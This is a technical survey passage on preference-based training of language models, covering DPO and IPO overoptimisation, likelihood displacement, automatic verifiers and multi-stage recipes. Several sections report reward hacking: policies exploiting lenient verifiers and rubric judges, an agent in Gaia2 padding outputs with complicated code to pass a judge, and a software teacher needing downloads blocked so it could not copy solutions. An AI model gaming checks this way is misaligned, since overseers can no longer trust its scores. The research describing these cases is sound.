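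As the models moved further from the reference policy, win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The evidence therefore supports the rise and fall more than it supports the particular formula.

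Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed when the peak had passed. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries. A developer using DPO therefore has to judge sampled responses during training, as one using a reward model does.

### A pair that is always judged the same way

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason the KL penalty can fail. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, that the reference policy gives equally often, and every recorded verdict favours A. The DPO loss then has no minimum, because only an infinite reward difference predicts a 100% preference. In the table, β is again the penalty weight.

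| Difference in implicit reward | DPO loss | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 73% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 30 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 95% |

With a penalty ten times as strong, the difference must be ten times as large to have the same effect, but nothing stops it from growing. In the limit the policy never gives B, whatever the value of β. If judges instead chose A 80% of the time and the data reflected this, the loss would be lowest at a difference of 1.39. The policy would then give A 80% of the time with β = 1 and 53% of the time with β = 10, so the penalty would work as intended.

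Preferences in real datasets often look unanimous even when people disagree. If people split 80–20 on a pair of responses, three independent verdicts will all agree 52% of the time, and a pair judged only once will always look unanimous. A single response that appears once and loses is enough to cause the problem, because DPO then pushes its probability towards zero.

Two-stage RLHF has the same flaw in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because trainers regularise the reward model. The model then underfits the preference labels, so the reward stays finite and the penalty can still counteract it. Zhang and colleagues later found that a DPO policy memorised random labels while a reward model did not, which is consistent with this explanation.

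Their remedy, IPO, maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of the Bradley–Terry reward. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has a finite quantity to oppose. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\bigg[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\bigg]$$

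IPO's loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward is exactly ½. In the example, A's probability is then 62% with β = 1 and 51% with β = 10. In small simulations with three actions, DPO converged at every penalty weight on the action that won all its comparisons, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO's fixed target exaggerates small differences in quality and shrinks large ones. Collecting several verdicts on the same pair reduces this problem, since a pair judged 80–20 has an effective target of 0.3, but most pairs have only one verdict. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a more serious objection, that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not how far each probability is from its value under the reference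 policy. As with DPO, a third response that nobody has judged could therefore take most of the probability without raising the loss.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses during training. They found this fall even without any initial fine-tuning, when training on a single prompt with one-word answers, so the earlier explanation, that the reference policy was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, is only partial. The table shows the largest fall in each setting, averaged over ten runs.

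| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Included "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Included "Yes" |

The first case is harmless, but in the other two the model moved towards the opposite answer. This happens because a language model scores each word by comparing an internal vector for the text so far with a stored vector for that word. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal vector along the difference between the two words' vectors.

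Suppose one component of these vectors records how affirmative a word is, with values of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is then −1 − (−2) = +1, so training pushes the text's vector in the affirmative direction. A push of one unit changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises. The more similar the two responses are, the less the difference between their vectors reflects what they share.

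Displacement can undo safety training. When the researchers used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. Replacing DPO with IPO in the one-word experiments did not prevent displacement.

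In the summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only later. A drop in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not a sign of failure by itself. Its effect depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

Sensitivity to exact wording also affects how well a DPO model's implicit reward judges new responses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. In a controlled test, the preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked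 paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

An explicit reward model scores the network's representation of the whole response, which is similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the particular tokens used, so raising it for one wording can lower it for another.

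Explicit rewards generalise better than implicit ones only in some settings. With models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on chat comparisons, explicit rewards were usually more accurate on text like the training data and on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, reports average scores of 55.4 for the implicit reward of one DPO model and 61.9 to 70.0 for several explicit reward models, but these models were not trained on the same data.

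Razin and colleagues also challenge the idea that implicit rewards are worse because a policy must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit one 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not produce a single correct cycle. This refutes the simplest version of the idea, but it is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues' version, which concerns how much data a policy needs on ordinary tasks, where good responses are common enough for the early tokens to differ in value.

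### Automatic checks and their loopholes

Replacing the learned reward with an automatic check removes errors in modelling people's preferences, but the check can have errors too. Suppose a policy answers 30% of problems correctly and gives wrong answers that pass the check on another 5%. If training changes these figures to 25% and 70%, the average reward rises from 35% to 95% while accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training on a fixed, imperfect check has this effect.

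*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) directly measured how training on a flawed signal affects true reward. The experimenters wrote a set of rules as code to serve as an exact check, then built seven flawed versions, each with a fault at one stage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the flawed checks and scored every response with the exact one. Compared with training on the exact check, one flawed check that was too lenient lowered the policy's true reward in every repeated run, and a second lenient check lowered it more. This evidence is cleaner than that from earlier studies, whose gold model was itself a learned estimate, but it covers only tasks that allow an exact check.

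Many tasks fall between the two, and for these developers use a language model to check responses against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such checkers on medical and scientific questions, using a panel of other models as the reference.

| Checker used in training | Agreement with the panel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–82% | Reward rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and levelled off |
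| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | Reward and the panel's score rose together |

The stronger checker reduced the problem, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the policy newly received credit for.

### What a separate reward allows

A developer can inspect and repair an explicit reward without retraining the policy from scratch. During training on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, one agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated code, which led the language-model judge to pass wrong answers. After the researchers noticed this and added a style check, the exploit stopped. In DPO, the reward and the policy are the same network, so a developer has no separate reward to repair.

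Developers can also train several reward models and score each response with a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. A response that exploits one model's error then gains little unless the other models share that error, which they often do because they learn from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, report in their paper's title that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

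Collecting new judgements of the policy's current responses and retraining the reward model addresses the cause more directly. If the constants in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula stay the same in each round and the distances add up, splitting training into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the numerical example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 4 from 1.23 to 4.00. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and the formula cannot hold for unlimited rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each further round brings a smaller gain. New judgements can also be used directly in another round of DPO, without a separate reward model.

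*GIFT* (2025) points out that a reward model can score any number of new responses between rounds of human judgement. DPO, by contrast, needs a labelled pair for every update. But the developer has to train and store the reward model and run it on every sampled response. Using an ensemble multiplies this training, storage and computation, and collecting new judgements takes people's time.

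## What released models and training reports show

Developers who train a model for release must choose among these methods under a budget and a deadline. Some describe their choices in technical reports. Some also publish the model's parameters from before and after a training stage, so outsiders can measure what the stage changed.

### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

InstructGPT learned from comparisons entirely through reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the recipe began with supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. OpenAI then fitted a reward model to comparisons and trained the policy against it on 31,000 prompts.

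Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 whose report Lambert led, used comparisons and reinforcement learning in separate stages. After supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, the developers trained the model with DPO on about a million preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts, where automatic checks supplied the reward. Conversation improved most in the preference stage, and the last stage strengthened skills such as maths. Lambert calls the preference data on-policy, meaning that the model itself generated the responses, but the DPO stage was offline because its dataset was fixed.

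DeepSeek-R1 relied mainly on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek started with more than 100,000 samples of reasoning from R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. It then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the scores levelled off, and used the resulting model to produce examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning. That round had about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek first used preferences in the final round of reinforcement learning, which combined automatic checks with reward models.

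### Specialists in 2026

Many recipes from 2026 train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merge them. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a version with three rounds of reinforcement learning on one model.

The first round covers maths, science, code and problems that require tools, with a pass-or-fail reward from a judge model or test system chosen for each domain. The second trains the model as an agent, using more than 10,000 software engineering environments as well as command-line and search tasks. The third covers conversation, writing, translation and role-play, and combines three sources of reward. Fixed rules are precise but apply to few qualities. Reward models that output a score are consistent and take little compute to train against, but policies exploit them easily. Generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation, are harder to exploit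 but noisier. The developers also added responses by human writers, because training only on model-written text tended to make the style verbose and formulaic.

Not all the evidence supports that view of generative reward models. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments on stories, policies trained with judges that wrote out their reasoning were usually worse than policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict. Mixing the three sources is a reasonable precaution when it is unclear which will fail on a given task.

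*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models. Tests and rules provide the reward where they can, and a generative reward model scores responses to other tasks using written criteria. The same network writes and scores the responses, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and produces robust scores. However, a network that scores its own responses may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, so its scores need checking against an outside judge.

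Moonshot had already used a similar arrangement for Kimi K2. Nain (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describes combining automatic checks with a critic that starts from preference data and then compares the model's responses in pairs. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces K2's successor, which was trained with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Lambert counts nine specialists in K3's training recipe.

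NVIDIA used preference comparisons at different points in training two models from the same family. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after reinforcement learning on automatic checks and on software tasks. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA starts with a shared round of reinforcement learning, then trains more than ten specialist "teachers", including one for chat that learns through RLHF. The chat teacher's reward model reads two responses, scores each and ranks them. NVIDIA built it from the Ultra model itself because larger policies had become better at exploiting the weaknesses of smaller reward models. The reward model can also follow principles supplied with the prompt, so developers can target a fault in the policy without retraining the reward model.

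NVIDIA trained another teacher to follow instructions and avoid false statements. It included preference data in this training to keep the other, narrower rewards from damaging the general quality of the teacher's responses. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the RLHF-trained teacher handled 20% of the prompts in one merging stage and 30% in another.

Rewards based on automatic checks also needed corrections. NVIDIA rewarded the Ultra software teacher when its code passed hidden tests, but had to delete later versions of the code from each task and block downloads to keep the model from copying the solution. The final reward also sometimes reinforced bad steps, so NVIDIA gave a negative advantage directly to the tokens of malformed tool calls.

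| Model | Role of comparisons or learned judgements | Other rewards in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model for reinforcement learning | None |
| Tülu 3 | DPO, before reinforcement learning | Automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reward models in the last stage | Automatic checks |
| GLM-5 | Two kinds of reward model in the third round | Pass-or-fail outcomes, fixed rules |
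| DeepSeek-V4 | The model's own scores, guided by written criteria | Tests and fixed rules |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Reward model that judges pairs, mainly for the chat teacher | Automatic checks |

Some developers use no preference comparisons in reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous automatic check, and that a reward model could have added enough noise to dominate the gradient. This reasoning does not apply to tasks that lack such a check, such as writing a tactful reply.

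### Merging the specialists

GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra all finish with a form of on-policy distillation. The student, which will become the released model, writes a response, and a teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. In GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the token's advantage is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\hat A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

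If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. Every token gets its own signal, so training doesn't require a group of responses to compare. GLM-5 used 32 responses per prompt in its reasoning round and one during distillation.

Distillation of this kind is closely related to the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Under the closed-form solution, maximising the KL-penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the best policy, π*. If a teacher had reached π* exactly, a student trained to match it would share the teacher's objective, but with a signal at every token instead of one reward at the end. In practice the equivalence is not exact, because teachers only approximate such an optimum and GLM-5 dropped the KL penalty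 from its reasoning round.

The teacher model can give feedback only on text that the student model generates, which limits what the student can learn. The next table gives some of NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
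| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student gained little from distillation on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA's explanation is that the teacher had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student had never seen these solutions and rarely generated similar ones. Offline preference training also has coverage problems, but here the student's responses fail to cover what the teacher learned. Briefly fine-tuning the student on the teacher's data before distillation raised its BrowseComp score from 33.0 to 44.4, but its Humanity's Last Exam score only from 26.3 to 26.7.

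### What a recipe can show

A training recipe shows that a combination of methods can produce a capable model. It is much weaker evidence that the combination was better than the alternatives, because each stage adds new data and computation as well as a new method. For example, the gains in the Nemotron table do not show how well DPO would have done with the same prompts and teachers.

Reports can also contradict each other. DeepSeek found that a distillation signal based only on the sampled token was noisy and often made training unstable, so it compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. NVIDIA tried matching more of the teacher's distribution and got worse results on some agent benchmarks. Both findings may be correct for the models tested, but another developer could not tell from the reports which method to use.

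Schedules also affect a recipe. NVIDIA trained its student and many of its teachers in parallel on different data, and added the extra fine-tuning before distillation to correct the mismatch. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* suggests that a shared fine-tuning stage might have avoided the problem, but the developers lacked the time and resources to test this systematically.

Tülu 3 used DPO in 2024, but GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra all use GRPO or a variant of it, and none of the stages described above for those three models uses DPO. This agrees with the experiments where fresh responses beat a fixed dataset. A simpler explanation is that a developer who has already built a system to generate and check millions of responses in maths and code can use it for chat with little extra work, even if DPO would have worked as well. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning keeps beating simpler methods,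 but says its benefit is hard to quantify.

The documented recipes may also differ from those used to train the strongest models. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not fully disclosed how they trained them. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, trailed the best proprietary models when it came out.

### How many parameters change

Released parameters provide evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's description. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public models before and after training and counted the parameters that had changed. They normally treated a parameter as unchanged if its value differed by no more than 0.00001. The table shows the share that changed under this rule and under a stricter one.

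| Method | Model | Moved by more than 0.00001 | Moved by more than 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3, 8B | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3, 70B | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| KTO | Eurus, 7B | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, 7B | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral, 7B | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2, 7B | 23.0% | 24.7% |

KTO is another direct preference method, and PRIME is reinforcement learning with rewards for individual steps. Training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning for about 8,000 steps changed 14% of its parameters, by the usual rule for counting a parameter as changed. Supervised fine-tuning changed between 85% and 94% of the parameters in the models Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

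The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is large, but the paper's headline range of 5% to 30% depends on the threshold for counting a parameter as changed. Under the stricter threshold, almost half of the PPO model's parameters had changed. The appendix also includes a model trained with ORPO, another direct method, in which 47% of parameters had changed even under the usual threshold.

These figures describe only the update; the finished model still uses all its parameters. They also do not measure how much each change matters, since a large change and a barely detectable one each count once.

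DPO and reinforcement learning can change a similar share of a model's parameters, so an outsider could not tell from that share which method a developer had used.

### Training only the parameters that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged parameters were needed for training. They trained a model in full, recorded which parameters had changed, and went back to the starting model. They repeated the training with the same data and settings but froze the parameters that had not changed the first time.

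| Training | Average score, full training | Average score, changed parameters only | Parameters that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, on reasoning and knowledge tests | 40.3 | 41.9 | 94.0% |
| PRIME, on MATH500 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 90.5% |

The restricted run therefore did at least as well. The frozen parameters match almost by construction, which inflates the share of matching parameters. If a fifth of the parameters were free to move, a 94% match overall would mean that about 30% of the free ones ended at different values. All the parameters matched to within 0.0001, but training moves most parameters very little, so many would probably match the starting model at that tolerance too.

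The test also doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, since the researchers had to finish a full run before they knew which parameters to train. A developer could save work only by predicting those parameters in advance, and some evidence suggests this is partly possible. Two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance. In another comparison, 59% of the parameters that changed in a DPO model also changed in a PRIME model trained on different data, compared with 23% expected by chance.

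Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates were nearly full rank, so they could not be compressed into a few directions. LoRA, a popular way to save memory, restricts updates to a few directions. However, one would expect scattered changes to produce full rank. If a random fifth of the entries in a large matrix change by random amounts, the update almost always has full rank, so the finding does not show that training needed all those directions.

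### Possible causes

Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that the sparsity comes from training on text close to the model's own. The best evidence for this is that supervised training on one Qwen model's own successful answers changed only 9% of its parameters, although it used the same kind of loss as ordinary fine-tuning. By contrast, DPO on data that the paper classes as unlike the model's own text changed more than 92% of the parameters in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

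Part of the reason may be that familiar text produces smaller gradients. When a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that token's score has size 0.1, compared with 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. But common optimisers rescale gradients, so their size doesn't fully explain the effect. The direction of the updates also matters, because steps in opposite directions cancel out.

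The KL penalty made almost no difference to the share of parameters that changed. GRPO changed 30.2% of a Qwen model's parameters with the penalty and 31.2% without it. Longer training increased the share at first, but in PRIME it levelled off at around 20%. At the end of that run, 72% of the parameters had not changed at any saved checkpoint, and another 8% had changed and then returned to their original values.

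The paper did not vary the learning rate or the number format, although both could hide small changes. The models store parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a parameter has to move by about 0.00006 before the stored value changes. The DPO experiment used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, which is roughly how far one step with a common optimiser moves a parameter. The stored value would therefore change only after about 120 steps in the same direction.

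| Parameter's size | Gap between stored values | Steps needed at this learning rate | Steps needed at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | About 120 | About 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | About 8 | 1 |

These figures assume that the training software keeps a more precise copy of the parameters in which small steps can add up, as it usually does. Many parameters that look unchanged may therefore have moved in that copy, but not far enough to alter the saved model. In a saved checkpoint, they look the same as parameters that received no gradient.

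Rounding could account for several of the findings. Supervised fine-tuning often uses a higher learning rate, which would change more stored values. Small parameters cross a rounding boundary more easily than large ones. Two runs from the same starting model begin with the same small parameters, so the parameters they change would overlap even if their data and algorithms differed. The usual threshold of 0.00001 hides changes only in parameters smaller than about 0.002, because the gap between stored values is wider than the threshold for larger parameters.

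Rounding and familiar text could both be causes. Comparing the public models cannot separate them, because the models came from different developers, who may have used different learning rates and numbers of steps. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on familiar and unfamiliar text at several learning rates, and measure the changes in both the precise and the rounded parameters.

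### Why sparse rewards do not explain sparse updates

It is tempting to suppose that a model with little reward to learn from will change few parameters. But a reward that arrives only at the end still affects every token of the response. If the response has an advantage A, its contribution to the policy gradient is

$$A\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The advantage is a single number that multiplies the whole sum, so it can scale or reverse the update but not pick out particular parameters. Which parameters change depends on the gradients of the token probabilities. These gradients pass through every layer of the network, so a response can change almost any parameter unless its advantage is zero, in which case it changes nothing.

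PRIME gives rewards for individual steps, yet it changed 23% of the parameters, which is between the shares for R1-Zero and DeepSeekMath. Supervised fine-tuning supplies a target for every token, and it changed from 9% to 94% of the parameters, depending on the model and the data.

Each judgement provides at most one bit of information, but that bit can decide between two updates that may each change every parameter in the network, so the limit does not imply sparse updates.

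Even when a reward depends on few features, training may have to adjust many parameters to make those features more common, because no single parameter corresponds to a feature of the text such as "cites a source." In the earlier example, judges cared only whether a reply cited a source, but the best policy also had to change how often it used each opening.
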